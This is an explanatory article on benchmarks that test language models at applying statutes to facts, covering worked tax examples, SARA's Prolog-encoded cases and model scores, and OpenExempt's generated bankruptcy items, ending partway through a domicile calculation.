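# Benchmarks that test whether language models can apply statutes to case facts

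## What it means to apply a statute to facts

*Statutory reasoning* means applying the written rules of a statute to the facts of a case. Each item in a statutory reasoning benchmark gives a language model the text of a statute, an account of some events and a question about the legal result. The benchmark's makers then compare the model's reply with an answer key. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) points out that this task differs from most reading tests because a law usually states a rule only once, so a system cannot learn the rule from repetition across many texts.

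The ability to apply statutes to facts has practical uses. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes courts using language models to sort incoming cases, lawyers using them for research, and members of the public using them to explain statutes. Members of the public often cannot check these explanations.

### How a statute is built

Lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives start from a template, set out in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). The general rule comes first, then the exceptions, then special rules for people or things that need different treatment. Definitions come later, with an effective date if the law takes effect on a day other than its enactment. The units within a section also have standard names, from largest to smallest: subsections (a),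 paragraphs (1), subparagraphs (A), clauses (i) and subclauses (I).

Section 7703 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Determination of marital status*, is short and has most of these parts. The Code is the US federal tax statute, and many of its other provisions depend on whether a person is married. Under the general rule in subsection (a), that depends on whether the person is married at the close of their taxable year, or at the time of their spouse's death if the spouse died during the year. A person legally separated under a decree of divorce or separate maintenance does not count as married.

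Subsection (b) is an exception for some spouses who live apart. It has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

- (b)(1): the person files a separate return and maintains as a home a household where a child has their main residence for more than half the taxable year, and the person is entitled to a deduction for that child under section 151;
- (b)(2): the person pays more than half the cost of maintaining the household that year;
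- (b)(3): the spouse is not a member of the household during the last six months of the year.

A person who meets all three "shall not be considered as married".

Much of the difficulty comes from cross-references. A reader has to turn to section 152(f)(1) to learn who is a "child" in (b)(1), and to section 151 for the deduction, with a proviso in section 152(e). Within the section, "such household" in (b)(2) and (b)(3) also refers back to the household in (b)(1). Holzenberger and colleagues call places like this slots, and a reader who fills one slot with Nora's house and the next with her mother's will misapply the section.

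Statutory definitions can also differ from everyday usage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a defined term keeps its statutory meaning wherever the definition applies. A woman can therefore be unmarried for tax purposes even though her husband is alive and they have not divorced. Drafters use "means" to introduce a closed list and "includes" to introduce one that leaves room for more.

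The version of a statute that applies depends on the date. A 2004 amendment added section 7703's reference to section 152(f)(1) for taxable years beginning after December 31, 2004; for earlier years, the reference was to section 151(c)(3). Section 7703 has no dollar caps, but section 151 of the Internal Revenue Code has one: a $6,000 deduction for each qualifying older person, for taxable years that begin before 2029. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *New and Immediate Relief for America's Seniors*, the deduction starts to shrink when an unmarried taxpayer's income exceeds $75,000. A 70-year-old with an income of $50,000 in 2025 gets the full deduction.

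### One rule, one fact pattern

A *fact pattern* is the short account of people, events, dates and property to which the law is to apply. Here is one of three sentences:

> Nora and Paul married in 2012, and on May 20, 2023 Paul moved out of their house for good. Their eight-year-old son lived there with Nora for all of 2023, and Nora paid $21,000 of the $30,000 that the household cost that year. Nora filed a separate return for 2023 and was entitled to a deduction for the boy under section 151.

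Does Nora count as married for 2023 under section 7703?

1. The test date under (a)(1) is December 31, 2023. Nora and Paul married in 2012, and nothing in the facts points to a death or a divorce. So far Nora is married.
2. Paragraph (a)(2) needs a decree, and the facts mention none. Moving out is not enough. The IRS's *Essential tax tips for marriage status changes* (2025) confirms that couples who have separated without a legal separation generally still count as married.
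3. Condition (b)(1) has several parts. Nora filed separately. The boy is her own son and lived in the house for 365 days, where 183 would do. The facts grant the deduction.
4. Half of $30,000 is $15,000, and Nora paid $21,000, so (b)(2) holds.
5. The last six months of the year began on July 1. Paul had left six weeks earlier, so (b)(3) holds.
6. All three conditions hold, and Nora does not count as married.

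Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the exemption amount in section 151 has been zero since 2018. Under section 151(d)(5)(B), the cut to zero does not affect whether a taxpayer is entitled to the deduction for the purposes of other provisions.

Small changes to the facts can reverse the result. If Paul had left on July 20, condition (b)(3) would fail and Nora would count as married. She would also count as married if she had paid exactly $15,000, since half is not "over one-half", or if the boy were her grandson, a case noted in UConn VITA's *Filing Status Interview Tips* (2022), a checklist for tax-preparation volunteers.

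Step 6 withdrew the conclusion "married" reached in step 1. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, therefore argues that at least some reasoning from statutes is *defeasible*, meaning that later information can defeat a conclusion, and that it is better modeled by default logic, a formal system built for such cases. A review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes the model as two layers, if-then rules and priority rules that rank them. Lawyers mostly take the ranking for granted. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup*, lists some of the conventions behind it: an exception beats a general provision, the specific governs the general, and a later statute amends an earlier one. Without these conventions, subsections (a)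 and (b) would contradict each other about Nora, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American lawyers call the steps of such an analysis IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, uses IRAC to sort its tasks. For Nora, the issue is whether she was married for tax purposes in 2023, and the rule is section 7703. Application means picking out the facts that matter under the rule (the date Paul left, the $21,000) and working out their effect. The conclusion states the legal result. It follows from the application when the law is clear and the facts are unambiguous, but otherwise reasonable lawyers can agree on the application and still reach different conclusions.

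The German counterpart to IRAC is *subsumption* (Subsumtion). German lawyers read a rule as a set of conditions joined to a legal consequence. They treat its application as a syllogism in which the rule is the major premise, the finding that the facts meet the conditions is the minor premise, and the consequence is the conclusion. Law students learn to write this out one condition at a time. They pose the condition as a hypothesis, define its terms, apply the definition to the facts and state a result. For (b)(3), a student would write that Paul might still have been a member of the household after July 1, that a member is someone who lives there, that Paul had lived elsewhere since May 20, and that he was therefore not a member. Subsumption divides the analysis into smaller steps than IRAC, which usually frames the whole question once. A benchmark needs similarly small steps if it records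 a *worked solution*, the chain of intermediate results that leads from the statute and facts to the answer.

### Neighbouring skills

A test of statute application can easily measure related abilities by accident. For example, asking a model to state the three conditions of section 7703(b) without the text tests recall, while giving it the entire Code and asking which sections are relevant to Nora's case tests search. Guha and colleagues separate recalling rules from applying them, and Hu and colleagues treat retrieval as a ranking task with its own measures.

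Interpretation is harder to separate from applying a statute. If Paul had taken a seven-month job abroad in May and meant to come back, whether he was still a "member of such household" would depend on what "member" means, which section 7703 does not define. Lawsky separates this work from the reasoning that starts once the meaning is settled. That separation makes an answer key possible, but it is partly artificial. Holzenberger and colleagues note the open texture of statutory language, and say that applying rules to cases is only one part of legal reasoning, which also draws on regulations and earlier judgments. Benchmark designers mostly deal with the problem by choosing facts that clearly fall inside or outside a rule.

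Predicting judgments is also different from applying a statute to facts. A court weighs disputed evidence and may have discretion, and a model can forecast outcomes from patterns in past decisions without applying any rule correctly. Some benchmarks include tasks that could count as either. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes immigration appeals among its rule-application tasks and uses the real decisions as labels, while *DAR* (2026), a later paper that uses the same appeals, calls the task outcome prediction.

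### The parts of a test item

A test question, or *item*, normally has instructions, the statutes, a fact pattern, a question and a required answer format. The instructions often contain assumptions that fill gaps in the facts, without which many items would have no single right answer. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), whose items concern the property that bankrupt people may keep from their creditors, tells the model to assume, unless the facts indicate otherwise, that a married couple owns everything jointly in equal shares and that all of it is for personal use.

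A benchmark designer first has to decide whether to supply the statutes. If an item leaves them out, a model may answer wrongly because it recalls the statutes poorly or because it applies them poorly, and nobody can tell which from the score. Supplying them makes the item long, with far more statutory text than facts. In the tax-computation items of Dou and colleagues, the statutes average 6,118 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the case facts average 83.

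Benchmark designers must next decide whether to edit the statute. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that depend on phrases such as "reasonably necessary", and either removed references to outside laws or copied in the relevant words. Holzenberger and colleagues cut highly specific tax sections and ensured that every remaining reference pointed to text within their selection. Editing makes the correct answers more certain but takes the benchmark further from real law, so the answers to the tax cases are not the ones current law would give. It may also help expose a model that answers from memory of the real statute, provided the edit changes the result.

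Tasks also differ in the form of the answer. A label ("married" or "not married") is the easiest to grade, but random guessing gets about half the items right. A dollar amount is hard to guess, but a wrong total reveals little about where the reasoning failed. A schedule shows more of the work. In the hardest task of Servantez and colleagues, for example, the model must list which exemptions protect which possessions, and for how many dollars each. An essay can show the whole argument, but someone has to read and grade it.

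### Precision, recall and F1

When the answer is a list, it can be partly right, and plain accuracy no longer fits. Suppose the key lists four exemptions that could protect a debtor's piano. A model names five, and three of them are on the key. *Precision* is the share of given answers that are right, 3/5 or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of right answers that the model gave, 3/4 or 0.75. (This recall has nothing to do with remembering law.) *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

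F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so listing many wrong exemptions alongside the right ones lowers the score sharply. A model that named 40 exemptions, including all four correct ones, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. Its F1 would be only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

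For yes/no items, researchers often report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If eight out of ten correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" has 80% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.89 for "no" and zero for "yes", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

### Statutes in code before language models

Computer scientists were applying statutes by machine decades before language models existed. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language that expresses rules and facts as logic and answers questions by search. Such a translation is called a *symbolic encoding*, and a program that computes answers from it is called a *solver*. Under the Act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either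 parent was a citizen or settled there. The code states this rule as one conclusion followed by its conditions.

The program worked backwards from the conclusion. To decide whether Peter was a citizen on January 16, 1984, it prompted the user for his date of birth (May 3, 1983), his place of birth and his father's name, and then for the father's own history. It then confirmed that Peter was a citizen and could display the chain of rules on request. If the program could not show that an exception applied, it treated the exception as absent. Step 2 of Nora's case relied on the same convention, since her facts never rule out a decree. For vague terms, the program gave qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

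Sergot and colleagues stressed that they aimed only to apply the Act mechanically, not to simulate legal reasoning in general. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research project on law and computing, adds that a user's reading of a vague term may not match a court's. Holzenberger and colleagues recall that experts are slow to build such systems and leave things out. Sergot and colleagues had translated the Act into a logic program by hand, and the user entered the facts one prompt at a time. A language model receives both the statute and the facts as ordinary prose, so it has to do the translation as well as the deduction.

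## Hand-written tax cases with an answer key in code

Holzenberger and colleagues released the tax dataset SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment) in 2020. Each case is written both as a few sentences of English and as a set of Prolog facts. Language models read the English, while a solver can compute the correct answer from the Prolog. Researchers were still running new models on SARA in September 2026.

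### Nine sections and 376 cases

The makers chose nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code for which Treasury Regulations offer good guidance. They cover tax rates (section 1), marriage and other legal statuses (2 and 7703), deductions and exemptions (63, 68 and 151), dependents (152), and the unemployment tax that employers pay (3301 and 3306). The pruned sections keep their original numbering, so SARA has a section 63(d) and a section 63(f) but no section 63(e). The makers also assumed every taxable year is a calendar year.

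The pruned text is still hard to follow. It is nested up to six levels deep. Of its subsections, 62 refer to time, 50 contain an exception or a substitution, and 55 require arithmetic. Many cross-references are implicit. For example, section 151(a) allows exemptions as deductions in computing "taxable income" without citing section 63, which defines the term.

The makers wrote two short cases for each subsection, one in which it applies and one in which it does not, for a total of 276 yes-or-no cases. Each case comes with a claim, such as that section 7703(b)(3) applies to Alice maintaining her home for 2018. The model must decide whether the statute and the facts entail the claim or contradict it.

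In the other 100 cases, the task is to compute how much tax someone owes. The makers built them by randomly combining yes-or-no cases into longer stories and fixing the inconsistencies by hand. The answers range from $0 to $2,242,833, with a median of about $17,400. Computing the tax can involve any of the nine sections, whereas a yes-or-no claim usually names the subsection to apply.

A law professor vetted the cases for coherence and plausibility. According to slides for a talk (Holzenberger, 2021), the professor specialised in tax and also checked the makers' interpretation of the statutes.

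### One case in English and in Prolog

ATYUN, a website that lists AI datasets, reproduces one complete yes-or-no case. Alice earned $100,000 in 2015, is unmarried, and has one exemption of $2,000 under section 151(c), which covers dependents. The claim is that her total exemption for 2015 under section 151(a) is $6,000. The facts and the statute contradict this because section 151(b) adds $2,000 for Alice herself, for a total of $4,000.

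In Prolog, with the name of the event shortened to "pay", the case looks like this:

```
income_(pay).
agent_(pay, alice).
amount_(pay, 100000).
start_(pay, "2015-01-01").
end_(pay, "2015-12-31").
s151_c(alice, _, 2000, 2015).

:- \+ s151_a(alice, 6000, 2015).
```

The first five lines record who received the income, how much and when. The sixth line records the exemption under section 151(c), with an underscore for a detail that does not matter here. The last line is the query. The symbol `\+` means "cannot be proved", so the query succeeds if the solver cannot derive a total of $6,000. No line states that Alice is unmarried, but the solver counts as false whatever it cannot prove, as in the British Nationality Act program.

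The makers described the facts of all cases with 61 such predicates, which cover things like marriages, payments and residences that the statutes mention but do not define. They translated each subsection into one rule, which is true if the subsection applies. The code also needs common-sense facts that the statutes leave out, for instance that a marriage ends when a spouse dies and that an event with no stated end is still going on.

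With all of this in place, the solver answers every case correctly. Holzenberger and colleagues present this as proof that a system that understands the language perfectly can solve the task. The result is more informative for the yes-or-no cases, because the case writers had decided in advance whether each subsection should apply. According to Servantez and colleagues, the Prolog encodings produce the answer key for the tax computations, so a perfect score on those is guaranteed, and a mistake in the code would become a mistake in the key.

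*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) works through one of the computations. Alice's husband Bob died on January 1, 2017. In 2019 she maintains the home where their son Charlie lives, has a gross income of $236,422 and takes the standard deduction. The task is to calculate how much tax she owes for 2019.

1. Under section 2, a widow with a dependent child at home can count as a "surviving spouse" if her husband died in either of the two preceding years. Those years are 2017 and 2018, so Bob's death just qualifies. The solution treats Charlie as a dependent.
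2. The standard deduction for a surviving spouse is $24,000, which leaves a taxable income of $212,422.
3. Surviving spouses pay the same rates as couples who file jointly. In section 1(a), the tax at this level is $35,928.50 plus 36% of the amount over $140,000.
4. The excess is $72,422, and 36% of it is $26,071.92. Alice owes $62,000.42.

If Bob had died one day earlier, Alice would not have been a surviving spouse in 2019, and steps 2 and 3 would have changed.

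### Paired cases and models without the statutes

The two cases in a pair concern the same subsection and have opposite answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets exactly half of them right. So does a model that considers only the subsection's topic and ignores the facts. The makers split the yes-or-no cases into 176 for training and 100 for testing, and kept each pair together so that a model would not be tested on a case nearly identical to one in its training set.

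Holzenberger and colleagues also tested whether models needed the law. They trained several systems, including the early language model BERT and a version of it trained further on court decisions. They trained three variants of each, one given only the claim, another the claim and the facts, and the third the claim, the facts and the relevant subsection. BERT scored 48% with the claim alone, 55% with the facts added, and 49% with the statute as well. Across all systems and variants, scores on the yes-or-no cases were between 47% and 55%, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

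Testing models without the statutes can expose a badly made dataset. If false claims tended to be longer than true ones, for example, a model could score well above 50% without any law, and a high score with the statutes present would mean little. SARA's wording contained no clues that these models could use. Their scores did not improve when the statute was present, so they were not using the statute either. The training method worked, since BERT reached 73.6% on a collection of general entailment questions.

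The same comparison is uninformative for the tax computations. All nine sections together were too long for BERT, so the researchers put the word "all" where the statutes would have gone. The systems scored between 5% and 25% on the 20 test computations, even though answers within some distance of the key counted as correct. Guessing $11,023 for every taxpayer scored 20%.

### Four smaller tasks

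*Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) revised the dataset. Holzenberger and Van Durme argued that a bare "yes" or "no" gave a model too little information about what it was supposed to learn. They divided the work into four tasks that resemble the steps of writing a Prolog program. Section 3306(a)(1)(B) illustrates these tasks. It makes someone an employer if they employed at least one person on 10 days, each in a different week, during the year or the preceding year.

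- *Argument identification* is marking the phrases whose meaning varies from case to case, such as "the calendar year" and "one individual".
- *Argument coreference* is working out which phrases mean the same thing. Here "some 10 days" and "each day" do.
- *Structure extraction* is linking the subsection to others on which it depends. The word "employment" leads to section 3306(c), and the employer and the employee have to stay the same on the way there.
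- *Argument instantiation* is filling in the phrases from the facts and deciding whether the subsection applies.

In the matching case, Alice employed Bob on 12 days in 2017. The last two, December 1 and December 3, fall in the same Monday-to-Sunday week. The other ten are all in different weeks, which makes eleven weeks, so the subsection applies.

The division showed where systems failed. Matching identical phrases solved coreference completely for 80.8% of subsections, but the figure fell to 16.4% when a model first had to find the phrases itself. Filling in the facts was by far the hardest task, even though Holzenberger and Van Durme generated about 75,500 extra examples by running the solver on every combination of a subsection and a case outside the test set.

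Their best model got 59% of the yes-or-no test cases right. In 39 of the 50 pairs, it gave the same answer to both cases, which guaranteed one correct answer per pair. In the other 11 pairs, it got both cases right ten times and both wrong once, which added 20 correct answers. The researchers suggest that the model was guessing on the 39 pairs and understood the ten it got entirely right. Coin flips would have produced about as many pairs with both cases wrong as with both right, so the ten-to-one split is better evidence of some skill than the 59% is.

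On the 20 test computations, their trained models scored 30%, while using the best single guess for every case scored 45%. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning*, later tried deciding new yes-or-no cases by comparing them with similar solved ones. They scored 57%, but the test set was too small to show a statistically significant improvement over the 2020 systems.

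The 2021 version became the usual one. LegalBench's copy of the yes-or-no cases is based on it, according to *sara entailment*, a task description from Hazy Research at Stanford.

### Three ways to compute a tax bill

By 2025, language models could take in all nine sections at once. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested them on all 100 tax computations and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

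- *Direct answer.* The model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
- *Own Prolog.* The model reads the same text but writes a program containing the relevant rules and facts, which the solver runs.
- *Encoded statutes.* The solver already has the human-written rules. The model translates only the facts, with five similar cases and their Prolog translations as examples. Another model, o4-mini, picks the five from the other 99 cases.

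A program that crashes, gives no readable answer or runs for more than ten seconds counts as an *abstention*. The table gives the results that Jurayj and colleagues report for the five largest models, as correct / wrong / abstained out of 100.

| Model | Direct answer | Own Prolog | Encoded statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
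| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

The best method differs by model partly because each method requires the model to do different work. To answer directly, the model must do everything at once, including the arithmetic. This suits *reasoning models* such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they reply. When the model writes Prolog, the solver does the arithmetic, but the model has to turn pages of tax law into code that runs. When the statutes are already encoded, the model only has to translate the facts. The chat models GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 improve most with this method.

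Abstentions explain much of the rest. GPT-5 gave 23 fewer correct answers and 11 fewer wrong ones when it wrote its own Prolog than when it answered directly, because a third of its programs produced no answer. About 80% of its programs that ran gave the right tax, slightly more than the 76% it got right directly. Only a tenth of o3's programs produced no answer, and o3 had been much weaker than GPT-5 at answering directly, so it gained from writing Prolog.

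With encoded statutes, DeepSeek-R1 makes 16 errors and DeepSeek-V3 makes 18, but R1 gets only 40 cases right, compared with V3's 78, because 44 of its programs fail. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches a model to imitate steps that Prolog would carry out anyway, and that long reasoning interferes with copying the format of the examples. R1's failures fit this explanation, but the other evidence is weak. The gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 is only six cases. In the smallest pair of models, with 32 billion parameters each, the reasoning model got 47 cases right and the chat model 42, although the paper describes chat models as consistently better at this task.

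Dou and colleagues also found, on the 35 hardest computations, that the best method depends on the model. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% when it wrote its own Prolog and 15.9% when it answered directly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.9% with Prolog and 41.2% when it answered directly.

Jurayj and colleagues note that the results with encoded statutes are not directly comparable with the others, because people first had to translate the law and the example cases into code. The examples may also be unusually helpful. All 100 computations come from the same stock of short cases, so the other 99 may well include one very similar to the case being tested, which a tax adviser with a new client could not count on having.

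Comparing the results of two methods can also help catch errors. Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-4.1's answers only when its direct calculation matched its result with encoded statutes. This left 47 answers, all correct, and the other 53 cases would go to a human expert. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, which the paper also estimates.

### Newer models

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, again requiring exact answers. These are their results for the tax computations, in percent:

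| Model | Direct answer | Encoded statutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 |

The solver raises the score of GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, by 72 points and that of GPT-5.1 by one. When the rules are already in code, the choice of model to translate the facts makes little difference.

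On the yes-or-no cases, using the solver lowered the scores of all twelve models that Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 94.9% directly and 86.8% through Prolog. The loss comes almost entirely from cases without arithmetic. On the 100 yes-or-no cases that involve numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 97% directly and 96% through Prolog. On the other 172, it scored 92% directly and 80% through Prolog. Those cases leave the solver little to calculate, but a mistake in translating the facts can still make the answer wrong.

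Scores for the same model can vary widely between studies. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models 91 of the tax computations and accepted answers within 10% of the key. GPT-5 mini scored 96.7%, Qwen3.7-Plus 93.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 91.6% and Kimi K2.5 89.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 29.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.9%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had measured 72.9% for GPT-5.2, even though their scoring rule was stricter.

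The likely cause is the reply format. Sadowski and Chudziak allowed only a single number (or a blank), and by default GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not reason before giving it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with a medium amount of reasoning and also asked for a short explanation. GPT-4.1 shows a similar gap: it got 48 of 100 computations exactly right for Jurayj and colleagues, but in the 2025 study by Sadowski and Chudziak only 24% of its direct answers came within 10% of the correct amount. When it wrote Python code instead, 77.1% did. A low score on these cases may mean only that the model could not write down its intermediate results.

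The 2026 study by Sadowski and Chudziak also tested models on cases with defective facts. In one case, Alice files separately and owes $6,621. The researchers added a sentence stating that she and Bob file jointly, and GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. Across 108 cases with such contradictions, the four strongest models gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, and none abstained on more than 15%. When the researchers asked them to check the facts instead of computing the tax, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. The same models handled missing facts better, generally leaving the answer blank when the researchers removed a figure that the calculation needed, such as Alice's income. SARA's own cases contain no deliberate defects of either kind, so they don't test for this weakness.

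### Scope, age and size

SARA covers only tax law, which suits code unusually well because tax statutes contain explicit thresholds and formulas. A model that calculates tax correctly may still be unable to apply a less explicit standard, such as whether a landlord acted reasonably.

SARA's statutes also differ from real law, sometimes even from the law that applied in the tax year the question covers. Alice's 2019 tax bill of $62,000.42 depends on a 36% bracket, but Congress had replaced those rates for 2018 through 2025. A model that applied SARA's text perfectly would therefore calculate a higher tax than a real widow in Alice's position owed.

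The original test set is also small, with only 20 tax computations, so each answer is worth five percentage points. Holzenberger and colleagues give a margin of error of almost 16 points for a score of 20%. Later researchers avoided such a small test set by using nearly all the cases, since they no longer needed the other 80 for training. The 2025 study by Sadowski and Chudziak used LegalBench's version, which has 96 computations. Kordjamshidi and colleagues list 100, but their percentages are consistent with 96. The missing four may have served as examples in prompts, as four of the yes-or-no cases did. Even with 96 cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by only one case when they answer directly.

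More cases would help, but Servantez and colleagues point out that someone has to write each SARA scenario by hand, which limits the dataset to a few hundred. In *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), two of SARA's makers, describe translating laws and cases into code as costly. But the code makes some additions easy. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed dollar amounts in the statutes and cases, then reran the Prolog to get a new answer key without solving anything by hand.

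Language models may also do part of the encoding. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had them turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model on its own reached 66% accuracy. When the researchers checked each cell of a form separately and had the errors repaired, the programs computed all 51 held-out tax returns correctly. The checks still relied on returns from human-written tax software.

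## Generated bankruptcy cases with a choice of state law

OpenExempt generates its cases with a program, whereas SARA's had to be written by hand. Servantez and colleagues released it in January 2026 and published it in July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Experts encode the statutes and label a stock of property once, and the program then combines these into as many cases as a researcher wants and works out the answers. The group used it to make a benchmark of 9,765 items.

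### What a bankrupt person can keep

When someone in the United States files for bankruptcy, much of what they own can go to their creditors. An *exemption* lets the person, whom the law calls the debtor, keep a certain kind of property, usually up to a dollar limit. Section 522(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* contains the federal list. For cases filed in 2024, its limits included the following, according to *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025), a notice from the Judicial Conference of the United States:

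- (d)(1): $27,900 in a home;
- (d)(2): $4,450 in one motor vehicle;
- (d)(3): $700 in any one household item, and $14,875 in household items altogether;
- (d)(4): $1,875 in jewelry;
- (d)(5): $1,475 in property of any kind, plus up to $13,950 of whatever the debtor has not used of the home exemption. Lawyers call this the wildcard.

Each state also has its own exemptions. Debtors generally choose between the federal list and the state's, and a married couple filing together must choose the same list. Some states have *opted out*, which means they forbid debtors to use the federal list. For example, Arizona's *33-1133. Other exemption laws* provides that "residents of this state are not entitled to the federal exemptions".

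Servantez and colleagues chose this area of law because they can make a case harder in small steps. A case is easy if the debtor owns only a car, but if the debtor owns eight things, several may qualify for the same exemption, and using it for one leaves less for the others. This resembles the knapsack problem in computer science, in which someone must pack the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. In the bankruptcy cases, each exemption is a separate bag that can hold only certain kinds of property.

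### Encoded limits and labelled property

OpenExempt covers the federal exemptions and those of Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The five states differ in how generous they are and in whether they have opted out. Each exemption exists in two forms, as statutory text for the model to read and as a structured record for the solver. The record can hold these constraints:

- a total limit for a single debtor and another for a married couple filing jointly;
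- a limit per item, such as the $700 for household goods;
- a limit on the number of items, such as one motor vehicle per person in Illinois;
- a fallback, which lets one exemption draw on the unused part of another, as the wildcard does;
- a mutual exclusion, which prevents a debtor from claiming two particular exemptions together, as under section 815.18(3)(b) of the Wisconsin statutes.

With the group's field names and the 2024 limits, the record for the wildcard would look roughly like this:

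```
citation:                11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(5)
single_limit:            1475
married_limit:           2950
fallback_exemption:      11 U.S.C. § 522(d)(1)
fallback_single_limit:   13950
fallback_married_limit:  27900
```

The limits for couples are twice as high because section 522(m) applies the exemptions separately to each spouse in a joint case.

SARA's Prolog contains rules for deciding whether a subsection applies, but an OpenExempt record does not. The solver could not determine from the jewelry record, for example, that a ring is jewelry. Experts made these decisions beforehand by labelling each of more than 500 assets, including vehicles, real estate and household goods, with every exemption that covers it in every jurisdiction.

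This keeps the encodings simple, but the accuracy of the answer key depends on the labels. If an expert overlooked an exemption that covers an accordion, every case that includes the accordion could have a wrong key. An error in one of SARA's hand-written cases would usually affect only that case.

### From a configuration file to a story

To generate new items, a researcher fills in a configuration file that sets the number of items, the share of debtors who are married, the states to include, and the ranges for how many assets debtors have and how many places they have lived. Other settings add irrelevant facts or mistaken opinions to the story. The program then draws a case at random within these bounds, with names, a filing date, a history of residences and a set of assets.

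At this point the case is structured data, which the program must turn into English. Servantez and colleagues decided against letting a language model write the story unchecked, because models often introduce subtle ambiguities or change facts that matter. For example, if a debtor moved 725 days before filing, a model might write that the move took place "about two years" earlier, and readers could no longer derive the answer in the answer key from the story.

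The group used language models only to suggest phrasings for parts of a story, such as a statement that someone owns something. A legal professional screened the suggestions, and the group turned them into templates with blanks for names, dates and amounts. Wording therefore varies from case to case. Date formats also vary, even within one short item that contains "14 July 2024", "Saturday, March 21st, 2020" and "29th of February 2024".

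The templates can produce clumsy prose, such as "a floor-length curtains with floral embroidery" in one published case. This mistake is harmless because the asset and its $280 value still match the structured data. A more serious drawback is that the templates describe facts more clearly than real clients do. A generated case may say that a debtor moved "their household", which suggests a permanent move, while a client might mention only a new job and a rented room.

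The code that Servantez and colleagues released assembles each prompt in a fixed order: the task, the assumptions to make, the answer format, the facts, any steps already solved, the statutes and a reminder of the format. According to the *Dataset Card for OpenExempt*, the published data also include the configuration and structured case behind each prompt, so readers can check an answer key against the facts the program used.

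### Luis Gonzalez moves to Arizona

In one published item, Luis Gonzalez filed for bankruptcy on July 14, 2024. He had moved to Delta, Pennsylvania, on March 21, 2020, and from there to Marana, Arizona, on February 29, 2024. The model must determine which exemptions he may claim, and its reply must end like this:

```
FINAL ANSWER: [YOUR FINAL ANSWER]
```

The answer itself "must consist of only a comma-separated list of jurisdictions". The prompt gives "FINAL ANSWER: Alaska, Federal" as an example.

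Under section 522(b)(3)(A), the choice of state law depends on the debtor's *domicile*, or permanent home, over a long period before the filing, so Gonzalez's current address does not settle it. The Arizona bankruptcy judge James Marlar explains in *Memorandum Decision* (2012) that Congress mainly wanted to stop people from filing to take advantage of lenient state exemptions.

The rule has two stages. If the debtor's domicile was in a single state for the 730 days immediately before the filing, that state's exemptions apply. Otherwise the 180 days before that period decide the matter, and the exemptions come from the state where the debtor was domiciled for the longest part of them. For Gonzalez, the steps are:

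1. The 730 days before July 14, 2024 run from July 15, 2022 to July 13, 2024. Two full calendar years would have started a day earlier, but 2024 was a leap year.
2. Gonzalez lived in Pennsylvania for the first 594 of those days and in Arizona for the last 136. He was not in a single state throughout, so the first stage gives no answer.
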